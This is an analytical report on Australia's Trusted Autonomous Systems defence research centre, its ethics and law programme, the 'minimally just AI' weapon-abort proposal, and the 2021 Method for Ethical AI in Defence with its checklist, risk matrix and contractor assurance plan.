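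Large arms companies led the first three projects: Thales at sea, BAE Systems on land and Lockheed Martin in the air. In 2020 Thales began "Mine Counter Measures in a Day", which developed teams of underwater and surface vehicles to clear mines before a landing. BAE Systems worked on groups of uncrewed ground vehicles that identify and evade threats. Smaller firms joined too, including the developers of Athena AI, a system that helps soldiers identify targets. A summary by Trusted Autonomous Systems lists 11 universities as participants.

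By about 2024, TAS had delivered 23 projects, according to its chief executive, Glen Schafer, in a promotional article on the trade site Defence Connect. The original federal fund had paid for only six of them. *Current Initiatives & Opportunities* (Scholz 2021), a presentation by Schafer's predecessor, Jason Scholz, lists the other sources of money as Queensland and the ADF directly.

### After June 2024

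The federal grant ran from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. By then, the government had decided to replace the fund that financed the grant with a new body, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator. The only commitment in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Next Generation Technologies Fund* was that existing contracts would continue on their agreed terms.

TAS appears to have continued under a shorter name after the grant ended. The Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, an undated directory entry, gives its former name as Defence CRC TAS Limited and puts its research staff at 20 to 100. Defence IQ's *Glen Schafer*, a conference speaker's page, names Schafer as chief executive for a panel on Tuesday 11 November, a date that matches the 2025 calendar. The company therefore probably still existed more than 16 months after the grant ended, though it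 is unclear who was funding it or how much research it was doing.

Defence has since moved to a different kind of centre. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) reports that the first will study operational energy and that Defence will choose its lead partner by competition. Because the centre deals with energy, it does not take over TAS's work on autonomy.

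### The ethics and law programme

TAS divided its work into industry projects and two "common-good activities" meant to be useful beyond any one project. One dealt with ethics and law, and the other with assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough to use.

The largest part of the ethics work was a joint programme between the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra. Liivoja led it with Jai Galliott of UNSW Canberra. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) claimed it was the world's biggest investment in understanding the social side of military robotics. The A$9 million was a serious commitment, equal to 18 per cent of the original federal grant.

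The programme had two main questions. Liivoja asked which legal and ethical limits apply to autonomous systems, and how autonomy could improve compliance with the law and with social values. Galliott asked what values the people who would use the machines hold, and thought that trusted cooperation between people and machines would be almost impossible without knowing this.

The University of Queensland lists its *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* as running from January 2019 to June 2024. In 2022, Liivoja published an article on weapons reviews with Damian Copeland and Lauren Sanders. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), which Liivoja co-wrote, presents a short case study on the development of Athena AI. It has the same main title as the 2021 method. TAS also produced a Responsible AI for Defence toolkit, which helps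 developers identify legal, regulatory and ethical problems.

### Minimally just AI

Just before the programme began, Galliott and Scholz had proposed a way to make weapons safer without asking them to make difficult moral judgments. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, called it "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. The weapon would recognise a short list of things that nobody may attack, and abort if it unexpectedly found one. It would work like this:

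1. People choose the target through the normal military process and send its details to the weapon.
2. As the weapon approaches, its software looks for protected symbols such as a red cross, signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight. It can also check its position against a stored list of hospitals, schools and religious sites.
3. If it finds something protected that the planners did not expect, it disobeys the order and follows a failsafe procedure chosen in advance.
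4. It records the decision so that people can review it.

The weapon never picks a target, so the software can only stop an attack that a person has ordered. Galliott and Scholz give the examples of a missile fired at a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. The red cross is easier to recognise because it is a standard symbol. For the train, the software would have to recognise an ordinary civilian object in time to stop the attack.

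Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would assess the full range of what is ethically permitted. Their example is the "ethical governor", a prototype by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. One part of the robot proposes a lethal action, and the governor tests it against rules, including proportionality, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In principle, such a machine could also identify an obligation to attack that its engineers had not foreseen. Galliott and Scholz argue that so much interpretation creates more opportunities for fatal errors, especially where the rules conflict.

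In 2018 they doubted that much more general AI was near, or that enough computing power would fit in a cheap weapon. AI has since become far more capable, which weakens that part of their case against the more ambitious machine. But proportionality also depends on facts that may never reach the weapon, such as the aircraft turning back in the earlier example, and better reasoning on board would not supply them.

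The best argument for MinAI is that its mistakes are less dangerous, because they don't lead the weapon to attack a new target. If the software misses a red cross, the weapon does what it would have done anyway. If it detects one that isn't there, the attack fails, which can endanger the troops who needed it, and the failsafe has to bring the weapon down somewhere harmless.

False alarms would still be a problem, because few attacks unexpectedly involve protected objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 1,000 strikes do, and that the software recognises the protected object in 80 per cent of those cases and wrongly aborts 1 per cent of the other strikes. It would prevent 4 of the 5 strikes on protected objects and about 10 lawful strikes, so roughly 70 per cent of its aborts would be mistakes. Sparing four hospitals or ambulances may well be worth aborting ten lawful attacks,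 but a commander who sees mostly mistaken aborts will be tempted to turn the software off.

Planners might also check less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their errors. If the software catches 80 per cent of protected objects, planners would have to send weapons towards five times as many before the harm returned to its original level. If dust, darkness or deliberate interference reduced the figure to 20 per cent, an increase of only a quarter would cancel the benefit. MinAI is therefore a valuable extra check on careful targeting but a poor substitute for it.

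The proposal also protects only people and places that the software can recognise as protected, and most civilians carry no symbol. MinAI would not protect the excavator driver in the earlier example. It might help the launcher's crew if they surrendered at 6:05, but only if they knew which signal the software recognised and the camera could see it.

MinAI is not a good argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Galliott and Scholz wrote that campaigners appeared to want a complete ban on AI in weapons, which would also rule out this safeguard. But the proposals from SafeGround and the ICRC concern weapons that select their own targets. They do not cover a missile that a person aims and whose software can only call off the attack. States could prohibit some autonomous weapons and still require MinAI in ordinary missiles.

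### How an enemy could abuse it

An enemy could paint a red cross on a missile launcher. Galliott and Scholz note that this kind of deception is illegal, and suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Their main safeguard is that only an *unexpected* symbol stops the attack. Once planners establish that a red cross is fake, they can tell the weapon to ignore it, so the trick would work only until someone discovered it. But if the planners were wrong, the same override would let the weapon hit a real ambulance, so MinAI offers no protection when planners confidently misidentify a target.

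An enemy could instead blind the weapon's sensor. Galliott and Scholz reply that someone who damages an incoming weapon in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian organisation, so the weapon no longer needs to look for protected symbols. This reply overlooks that the launcher's crew could jam the sensor while an ambulance is parked beside them. The designers would have to choose what a blinded weapon does. If it aborts, jamming becomes a reliable defence for any target. If it continues, the ambulance loses its protection whenever the enemy jams the sensor.

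Neural networks, the usual software for recognising objects, can be fooled by markings on an object. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to a stop sign, and the software misidentified it as a 45-mph speed sign every time. An enemy might use similar marks to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to give a tank a red cross that only the software would detect. Another team found that the same trick failed completely against software that first had to locate the sign in the picture, as a weapon would. Galliott and Scholz thought it hard to imagine markings that would fool such software at every distance, angle and light level, though they wanted more research.

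Galliott and Scholz also proposed that governments share the code and images openly, so that researchers could find weaknesses and poorer countries could afford the software. Openness suits a humanitarian safeguard, since every army would benefit from other armies having it, but it would also let an enemy practise against the exact software in the weapon. Sharing would make most sense if somebody were responsible for quickly fixing weaknesses in weapons already in service. Galliott and Scholz accept that adding MinAI to an existing weapon would require a new legal review.

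### Rules for boats with nobody on board

The assurance work addressed the problem that maritime law is written for ships with crews. The international collision rules, for example, require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that the normal rules on crewing, safety equipment and watchkeeping do not suit a vessel with nobody on board, and that such vessels need their own standards. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), the national regulator, had set out its medium-term approach in a February 2020 policy and expected the use of these vessels to keep growing (AMSA 2020).

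Rachel Horne led this work at TAS. In the University of York's *Global collaboration to share expertise*, Horne describes the aim as finding out why autonomous technology is hard to use at sea, in the air and on land, and then removing some of the obstacles. The main product was a code of practice for autonomous and remotely operated vessels, which TAS published in April 2022. It covers design, construction, survey (the inspection of a vessel) and operation. The 2024 case study applied the code to newly built vessels.

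TAS had consulted industry on the code the year before. The work then covered airborne drones as well as boats and submersibles, according to Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles* (2021), but the published code is for vessels. TAS also supported development of a high-altitude airship that could hold its position by itself, and the airship reached a first test flight.

TAS also built a website, the RAS-Gateway, to help operators work through the regulations. Advance Queensland, a state government innovation programme, describes one tool that identifies the rules and processes for a particular vessel and another that gives guidance on the collision rules. Horne also submitted Trusted Autonomous Systems' *Submission in response to the Independent Review* (2022) to a federal review of vessel safety law. TAS was therefore writing safety guidance for autonomous vessels while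 also trying to make the vessels easier to use. These aims can be compatible, since some rules, such as those about crew cabins, don't make an uncrewed vessel safer, but having one organisation pursue both is a good reason to have an independent regulator.

Australia has an independent approval process for uncrewed boats. Companies and researchers demonstrated such vessels at a TAS event in 2022. The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), a government agency, recorded that the maritime regulator and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority gave approval. Both bodies were separate from the vessels' developers and could have refused.

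The code does not cover choosing targets, so it does not address the hardest questions about weapons, including the question of performance standards, which Sanders found missing from the nine stages.

### Ethics research on a weapons budget

Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons has reason to be suspicious of ethics research that a weapons programme pays for, even if the researchers are honest. A funder can choose people who already accept its aims, ask them questions that take the programme for granted, and then cite their research as proof that it is acting responsibly, whatever they conclude.

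Some of the evidence about TAS supports this suspicion. The two questions Liivoja set out in 2019 were about the limits on autonomous systems and their possible benefits, not whether Australia should develop autonomous weapons at all. Galliott had already argued against a ban, in an article with the man who was running TAS by 2021. Schafer later said that without trust, new technology lacks the "social licence" it needs for users to accept it. On that view, ethics work is useful partly because it helps the technology succeed.

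The Athena AI case study has a similar problem. Roberson and colleagues were describing a project in which their own organisations had a stake, so their account is weaker evidence of success than an outside evaluation would be. Of the six authors, four worked at TAS, one worked at the company that developed the system, and Liivoja led a programme that TAS funded. They disclosed these affiliations on the first page.

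Liivoja answered in 2019 that the funding showed the government's commitment to developing the technology responsibly, and that autonomous systems might save lives where they are more reliable than people. The first point is unconvincing because critics would expect a funder to want people to say it. Galliott's more practical answer is better. Engineers will decide how a weapon can be cancelled and when it must abort whether or not ethicists are involved, and someone who understands the law can improve those decisions only by working with the engineers early.

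Lawyers close to Defence have also published serious criticism that is hard to dismiss as public relations, including Sanders's doubts about the nine stages and Copeland's about the traditional weapons review. The Army has even published *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, in which Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether the race for military AI is as critical and inevitable as people often say.

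Still, Sanders and Copeland were asking how to control these weapons better, and a weapons programme can readily use that kind of criticism. A stronger test is whether ethical objections could stop a project. Under the published rules for Defence research centres, the board approved projects that the centre had developed with its participants and a scientific and engineering panel. The rules gave ethics researchers no veto. Defence could have answered much of the suspicion by giving them one, or by funding some of the research through an independent body that was also free to support opponents of the weapons.

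## The 2021 method for ethical AI in Defence

Kate Devitt and Jason Scholz of TAS also helped to write a practical ethics guide for military AI projects, which the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) published. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan, Scholz et al., 2021) sets out five questions to ask about any AI system, 20 topics to consider when answering them, and three documents for developers to complete. The guide is based on a workshop and states on its first page that it is not an official position of Defence.

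### The Canberra workshop

Plan Jericho, the Air Force's innovation programme, began developing a workshop in 2018, and DSTG and TAS joined it in early 2019. The workshop brought 104 people from 45 organisations to Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. They came from the armed forces, government departments, universities, the ICRC and companies such as BAE Systems, Boeing and Thales. The published list of organisations includes no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, so the results reflect only some of the views in the debate.

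The organisers set up eight tables, each for a different use of AI. One covered the use of force, including autonomous weapons, and others covered subjects such as personnel and logistics. At each table, participants discussed a possible military use, searched the internet for evidence, and typed ethical claims, which the organisers called hypotheses, into the online platform BetterBeliefs. A hypothesis had to be a simple statement that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers' example was that dogs ought to be the only companion animals allowed in aircraft cabins on domestic flights. Other users could vote on a hypothesis, add evidence for or against it, and rate the evidence out of five stars.

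The organisers did not include a table on command, one of the ADF's six warfighting functions, because command overlapped with the other five. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that this was somewhat controversial, since there is significant evidence that AI will affect command more than any other function. Command still became one of the 20 topics, but it might have received more attention with its own table.

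The organisers wanted more than the safe opinions of senior people, so they encouraged participants to add radical ideas and claims they did not believe. They also kept the platform open for 30 days after the workshop and gave a prize to the most active and best-rated contributor. Even so, only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. On average, each hypothesis received about 11 votes and fewer than three pieces of evidence, and each user voted on only about 17 of the 84 hypotheses.

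### Weight of evidence and degree of belief

The platform gave every hypothesis two scores. The degree of belief was the share of voters who agreed, from 0 to 1. The weight of evidence had no upper limit and depended on how much evidence users had added and how highly others rated it. Evidence against a hypothesis cancelled out evidence for it, so a contentious hypothesis would end up with a weight near 0.

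The organisers kept a hypothesis only if it had a weight of evidence above 7, a degree of belief above 0.8, more than 2 pieces of evidence and more than 11 contributors. If 12 people voted, at least 10 had to agree, because 9 out of 12 is 0.75.

With so few voters, chance could easily affect the result. If 70 per cent of experts would accept a claim and 12 experts chosen at random vote on it, there is about a 25 per cent chance that at least 10 will agree, which would put the claim above the threshold. A claim that 85 per cent of experts would accept has about a 26 per cent chance of falling short. The real voters were also not a random sample, because they chose whether to use the platform and which hypotheses to vote on.

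More seriously, the thresholds remove disagreements, which are often the most important part of an ethical debate. Suppose a participant had proposed that no Australian weapon should select a person as its target. If half the voters agreed, the degree of belief would be 0.5, and good evidence on both sides would push the weight of evidence towards 0. The claim would fail both tests even if everyone at the workshop considered it important. Devitt and colleagues left the rejected hypotheses out of their results but suggested them for further study.

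The scores can show that a group of informed people, after looking at some evidence, broadly agreed on a claim. This is reasonable support for putting a subject on a list of things to consider, but it can't show that the list is complete or that a widely accepted answer is right. The authors themselves call the data "patchy". They also shaped the final topics by consulting DSTG, the ADF and TAS after the workshop and by looking at existing ethics frameworks, so a topic's place on the list doesn't prove that the participants voted for it.

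Devitt had a commercial interest in the BetterBeliefs platform. She had co-designed it at Queensland University of Technology, which owns the intellectual property, and was chief executive of a company that licensed it. In an appendix, she states that DSTG paid nothing for the trial, that she told participants about her interest, and that a colleague handled any commercial enquiries. This is a thorough disclosure. Her interest gave her a reason to present the platform as useful, but not to favour any particular ethical conclusion.

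Scholz's interest is more relevant to the content, and the declaration does not cover it. One of the 20 topics promotes "minimally just" AI, a safeguard Scholz had proposed with Jai Galliott, who was also on the workshop's list of speakers and facilitators. The proposal may still deserve inclusion, but readers should know that Scholz helped write the guide that promotes it.

### Five facets and 20 topics

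Devitt and colleagues grouped the topics under five "facets", each with a question.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command; education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation |
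| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability; explainability |

Some topics have little to do with weapons. "Data subjects" is about Defence's own staff. For example, an analyst could combine an anonymous survey with personnel records to work out who wrote a critical comment. "Sovereign capability" is about the danger of depending on foreign suppliers, which is mainly a strategic concern.

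Command is one of the most important topics for weapons. Participants asked who commands an AI system: the people who wrote the algorithm, bought it, deployed it or relied on it. One suggestion was to spread responsibility across every person and machine that helped to cause a decision. This would keep an operator from taking all the blame, but a machine can't answer to a court, and people with only a small share of responsibility might feel less responsible. Devitt and Copeland later added that legal responsibility ultimately lies with humans.

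The topic of confidence covers a technical problem for the invented loitering munition from the earlier sections. An operator needs to know how likely the software is to have classified an object correctly, and whether it has ever learned to recognise that kind of object. Many neural networks calculate their confidence figures with softmax, which converts the network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages can't show whether the object is of a kind the network has learned.

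Suppose the munition's software has learned only two classes, launchers and bulldozers, and its camera sees an excavator. The network gives "launcher" a raw score of 4 and "bulldozer" a score of 0.5. Softmax raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

*e*^4 / (*e*^4 + *e*^0.5) = 54.6 / 56.2 = 0.97

The operator sees a 97 per cent match with a launcher, although the object is an excavator that looks only slightly like one. The figure is high because the software divides all the probability between launcher and bulldozer, with none left for "neither", and the excavator looks even less like a bulldozer. Devitt and colleagues want software to report separately on whether an object belongs to any class it was trained to recognise. They cite a method that runs the same image through the network many times, with different parts switched off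 at random. If the answers vary widely, the operator has a reason to distrust the 97 per cent. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to show people several kinds of uncertainty without overloading them. An operator with 15 seconds would have little time to read a second figure.

Under "scope", participants doubted that giving a person the final decision is always enough. People make mistakes, and in a fast engagement their intervention can make things worse. This is consistent with Australia's argument against a single standard of control at the moment of attack. But under "human factors", participants warned that too much reliance on automation can weaken people's skills, so control that depends on human intervention may become less effective over time.

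The "authority pathway" topic covers AI that helps people make better decisions. The guide's main example is the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software combining all the evidence might have prevented the mistake. However, their footnote shows that a lack of information was not the only problem. Computer records confirmed that the airliner was sending a civilian signal, and another ship confirmed that it was climbing, yet several people on the *Vincennes* remembered a military signal or reported a descent. Speedboats were attacking the ship at the time, and its captain believed he faced a coordinated attack. An AI system would have helped only if it had made the crew notice the evidence against that belief within the few minutes available.

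The most surprising gap is in the law facet, which has no topic for distinction or proportionality. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* mentions both rules elsewhere, but a team building a weapon would need to look beyond the 20 topics for the two hardest legal questions about it. The facet's two topics are both about how AI could do good. Software that recognises protected symbols might prevent attacks like the one on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which American forces carried out even though the hospital was on a no-strike list. Drones might also help to limit conflicts, because shooting one down kills nobody. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* cites Donald Trump's explanation that he called off a strike on Iran in June 2019 because killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. However, a government may also be more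 willing to send a drone into disputed airspace if no pilot can die.

On explainability, participants discussed the Boeing 737 Max, whose automatic flight control system contributed to crashes that killed hundreds of people. According to Devitt and colleagues, neither the operators nor the testing authorities knew enough about this system. Its logic could have been explained, but the people who needed the explanation did not receive it, and a more explainable algorithm would not have changed that.

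### Why the authors chose questions

Many sets of ethical principles for AI already existed by 2019, and Devitt and colleagues decided not to write another for Defence. Workshop participants had pointed out that existing principles differed in type and justification and could contradict one another. Some fitted military work badly. Under the Australian government's civilian principles, for example, people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its decisions. A soldier could use such a process after software recommended against a promotion, but it would be useless to someone a weapon was about to attack. Participants wanted Defence to consider which military decisions people could contest, and to tell the public where its rules would differ from the civilian ones.

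Some evidence suggests that principles do little by themselves. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) cites a survey of software engineering students and professional developers, in which the answers of those who had read a code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not. Developers who have to answer a question must at least write something about their own system.

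Questions constrain developers less than principles do, because almost any answer is acceptable. Devitt and colleagues reprint the American principle that military AI should be "governable", which includes "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that behave in unintended ways. A loitering munition with no cancel command and no automatic abort would clearly violate this principle, but its developer could still answer the Australian question "How is AI controlled?" by citing the limit on its search area.

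Blanchard and colleagues make the most important criticism of the method, which is that it does not explain how to derive ethical requirements from the facets or specify the wider process that would keep its results reliable and repeatable. For example, the developers of the invented munition might write under the "human factors" topic that an operator can cancel an attack within 15 seconds. To turn this into a requirement, they would need to write something like "95 per cent of trained operators must cancel a false match in time while watching two munitions". Testers could check this, and someone would have to justify the choice of 95 per cent. The guide also offers no way to resolve conflicts between topics. A longer cancellation period would give the operator more control, but it would also give a mobile launcher more time to escape.

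In fairness, Devitt and colleagues were reporting on one workshop and recommended more. An engineering standard, IEEE 7000-2021, also provides much of the missing step, because it describes how engineers can turn people's values into system requirements. Devitt and Copeland say the method is closely aligned with the standard. Using the 20 topics to find problems and the IEEE process to write requirements would work considerably better for a project team than using either alone.

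### The checklist

The checklist is the simplest of the three tools. It has six parts:

1. Describe the military context in which forces will use the AI.
2. Explain the types of decisions it supports.
3. Explain how it works with human operators and what protects it against misuse.
4. Explain the ethical or other frameworks the team will use.
5. Employ experts to guide development, for example in military ethics, law and human factors.
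6. Employ suitable methods of verification and validation to reduce risk.

The second part is more useful than it looks. At the workshop, the engineer Tristan Perez classified decisions by how many decision-makers are involved and whether they decide once or repeatedly. Launching the munition is a single decision, after which the software makes a series of decisions as it examines each vehicle in turn. If an enemy reacts by jamming the video link or disguising vehicles, the situation becomes a game in the decision-theory sense, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Tests without an active opponent could then be very misleading. Developers who completed this part carefully would learn that they needed all three kinds of test.

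For the third part, they would describe the 15-second cancel command and consider how someone could misuse the weapon. For example, a unit might switch off the rule that makes the munition abort when it loses its video link. One countermeasure would be to require a second person's authorisation.

The checklist is weak because a team can complete it honestly for an unacceptable weapon. No result would stop a project, and no one outside the team has to approve the answers. The checklist won't restrain careless developers, though it can help conscientious ones remember what to consider.

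### The risk matrix

The second tool is a table with eight columns and one row for each project activity. Devitt and colleagues include a sample row about bias, shown here beside a row for the invented munition.

| Column | The authors' sample | The invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "AI project activity" | Train and test the target-recognition software |
| Ethical issue | Identify and reduce unjust bias in the algorithm | Test and evaluation: some civilian machines are missing from the training images |
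| Risk | High | High: the legal reviewers may reject the weapon |
| Actions | Evaluate bias and reduce it | Fly the munition past excavators and bulldozers the software has never seen |
| Timeline | First and second quarters | Finish before the legal review |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | 1,500 flights without a false match |
| Assignee | "Stakeholder #1" | The head of testing, by name |
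| Status | 50% complete | 600 flights completed (40%) |

The assignee column is the best part of the matrix. Naming a person beside each risk is a good remedy for the diffusion of accountability that Sanders warned about, as long as that person has the money and authority to act. For example, a head of testing is only nominally accountable if they can't afford 1,500 flights.

The risk column has a serious flaw, because the team is asked to estimate only the risk "to the project objectives" if it does not address the issue. For the munition, the obvious entry is that lawyers might refuse to approve it. The risk that it will kill an excavator driver counts only if the death would damage the project. The paper's sample has the same problem, because its intended outcome is to reduce the risk to the project rather than the harm to people affected by bias. Defence could fix this by adding a second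 column for the risk to people, which might change the ranking. For example, a fault that is unlikely to show up before delivery poses little risk to the contractor's schedule, but it would rank high in the second column if it would kill civilians near the target.

The status column also needs more than a percentage. If the munition had mistaken three excavators for launchers in its first 600 flights, it would already have missed its goal of 1,500 flights without a false match, but the developers could still truthfully report that testing was 40 per cent complete.

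The matrix has no scale for deciding what counts as "high", although a high enough risk is supposed to trigger the third tool.

### LEAPP, the plan for contractors

A contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) for a larger or riskier AI project. Appendix G of the guide contains a draft "data item description", the part of a defence contract that specifies what a document must include. Defence would use the plan to follow the contractor's work, assess progress and risk, and prepare for its own tasks, including Article 36 reviews.

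Under the draft, the contractor has to explain:

- where the software will operate and what decisions it will make or support
- how it works with operators and what prevents misuse
- which ethical frameworks and which legal and ethical experts guided its development
- how, and at which points in the design, the contractor will test its legal and ethical aspects
- how the contractor will supervise subcontractors and manage their records
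- how it divides functions between people, hardware and software
- what training operators and maintainers will need
- how it will answer the five facet questions.

The contract may also require a working group on legal and ethical assurance. In that case, the contractor has to describe the group's members, purpose and meetings.

Tests at set points in the design would be especially useful for the munition. A LEAPP could schedule a test of the 15-second cancel command with real operators while the interface was still a prototype, long before the rehearsal in which one crew was too slow. The rules for subcontractors would also help, because the company that builds a weapon may buy its training images from another firm and know little about which excavators they show.

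Stanley-Lockman's (2021) report *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, which compares the approaches of American allies, explains why contractors might take the plan seriously. In passages that Devitt and Copeland quote, she argues that a contractor who ignores a legal or ethical risk may face delays later or endanger the sale. She ranks the link between risk assessments and checks that requirements have been met among the most concrete practices any American ally had developed by then. The threat of delay or a lost sale gives contractors an incentive only if Defence is prepared to delay or refuse a weapon it urgently wants.

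The contractor must write a LEAPP if the ethical risk is "above a certain threshold", but Devitt and colleagues do not define it. Two companies could therefore rate the same munition differently, and the one with the lower rating would avoid writing a LEAPP. It would be simpler to require a LEAPP for every system that recognises, recommends or selects targets.

The LEAPP is also a plan rather than a report of results, so a contractor could describe its test methods in full without promising to hand over the data. A legal reviewer would still need a separate right to see it. The draft makes the LEAPP subordinate to four other documents, including the verification and validation plan. If that plan included funding for only 300 flights and the ethical case needed 1,500, the LEAPP would probably have to give way. The draft's only reference document is an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical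 AI", with "XXXX" where its number should be. In November 2021, Devitt and Copeland confirmed that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework specifically for AI in Defence.

### American and British tools

Stanley-Lockman's report, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, placed Australia and France among the US allies with the most clearly articulated approaches. At that time, Australia had practical tools but no official principles for them to implement. According to the report, the US Department of Defense had adopted five ethical principles in February 2020 and then concentrated on putting them into practice, but it was still developing its tools.

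The Americans have since produced considerably more. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, issued worksheets for planning, developing and deploying AI. A department-wide plan followed in June 2022, with more than 60 lines of effort, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Blanchard and colleagues note that this plan named the offices responsible for each task and estimated when they would finish. The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) gave project teams further resources. The toolkit's website describes its aim as turning ethical principles into "concrete benchmarks for each use case", a step the Australian method lacks.

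The American tools have some of the same weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues object that the Defense Innovation Unit asks teams whether they have "clearly defined tasks" without explaining what counts as clear. They also criticise both American documents for leaving difficult ethical decisions to people who may have no training in ethics. The Australian checklist is somewhat better here, because it tells teams to employ ethics experts. In January 2026 a new American military AI strategy put more emphasis on speed and ordered officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, so it is unclear how much influence the earlier tools still have.

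Britain has given its rules a stronger official status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* is a directive for teams across the ministry, and its scope includes object recognition in surveillance systems and learning algorithms in autonomous ones. The ministry acknowledges that many supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet meet a requirement must understand the risk and plan how it will comply. The ministry has published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). According to the UK Defence Journal, each of the ministry's major organisations has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance.

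The Australian method compares well with these tools in content. A British or American engineer could learn something from the LEAPP's treatment of subcontractors or the discussion of confidence. The method's main disadvantage is that no Australian official had to use it, whereas British teams must follow their ministry's directive.

### Did Defence ever use LEAPP in contracts?

Defence released the guide on 16 February 2021, more than 18 months after the workshop. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) said the findings would support the "potential development" of policy, doctrine, research and project management. Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, said that people should consider ethics while developing the technology. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts said that applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed military jet, would help Defence explore autonomy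 and AI. The aircraft first flew 11 days after the guide's release, so the method came too late for most of the original design, though it could still have influenced later software.

When the guide came out, the three tools were still under internal review. Devitt and colleagues wrote that Defence and industry would comment on the draft LEAPP before anyone considered it for contracts. In November 2021, Devitt and Copeland reported early uses of the method by a company and in research, including a DSTG case study published the following year (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, *Case Study*, 2022). They confirmed that the government had not formally adopted the method, and none of the uses they listed was a contract that required a LEAPP.

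No public evidence has emerged that Defence ever put a LEAPP into a contract. Defence mentions neither the 2021 method nor the LEAPP in its 2025 policy on responsible AI. The Digital Transformation Agency, which provides a general AI contract template for the Australian government, directs buyers to civilian guidance such as Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the AI Technical Standard.

Defence may have used LEAPP without leaving a public record, because many defence contracts are confidential and a project office could have borrowed the draft without announcing it. But if LEAPP had become a standard requirement, there would probably be some public trace, since companies bidding for work would have needed to know about it. Defence could settle the question by stating whether any contract has included the plan and, if the review rejected it, publishing the reasons. Companies would then know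 whether to prepare for it, and other governments could learn from whatever had gone wrong.

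## Two trials of the method

Defence may never have required a LEAPP, but two published projects applied other parts of the 2021 method. In the first, a researcher used the method's 20 topics to look for ethical risks in a hypothetical control system for uncrewed vehicles. In the second, a Brisbane company developed Athena AI, a decision aid for soldiers, with TAS funding.

### One operator and 17 vehicles

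The imagined system was based on a real one called Allied IMPACT, or AIM. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built it as a research system that lets one person control many uncrewed vehicles at once. The operator chooses a "play", such as "search an area". The software proposes a vehicle and a plan, which the operator approves. At an exercise in 2018, a single operator managed 17 vehicles. Each vehicle would usually need a team of about four, so one operator could replace 68 people or more.

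Two of AIM's eight modules put rules into the software, which is one way to stop a limit from getting lost between stages. The Authority Pathway takes the operator through nine steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before a weapon can fire. COMPACT compares each proposed plan with policies such as airspace rules.

Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a later version that a military could deploy. It would estimate the operator's mental workload from their voice and eye movements. When the workload was high, it would show the operator less information and do more of the work itself.

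Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, had about eight weeks for the study. She read the technical documents, interviewed six experts and saw a demonstration of AIM. She then went through the 20 topics one at a time and used the method's five facets to sort the problems that operators had reported in 2018. She wrote a scenario to illustrate each serious risk she found. She adapted the checklist but did not use the risk matrix or the LEAPP, so her study provides no evidence about the LEAPP, which is the tool intended for contracts.

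### Seven invented scenarios

In one scenario, a drone detects suspicious activity in a building. A ground robot goes inside and finds no people, but it does find toys and children's books, so the software classifies the occupants as probably children. Soldiers outside disagree. They know of earlier gunfire from the building, have glimpsed adult-sized figures, and suspect that a parked car with child seats is a decoy. The software gives no confidence figure. The commanders, who have little experience with such systems, accept its classification over the soldiers' judgement and decide to clear the building with tear gas. Enemy fighters run out and open fire, causing casualties.

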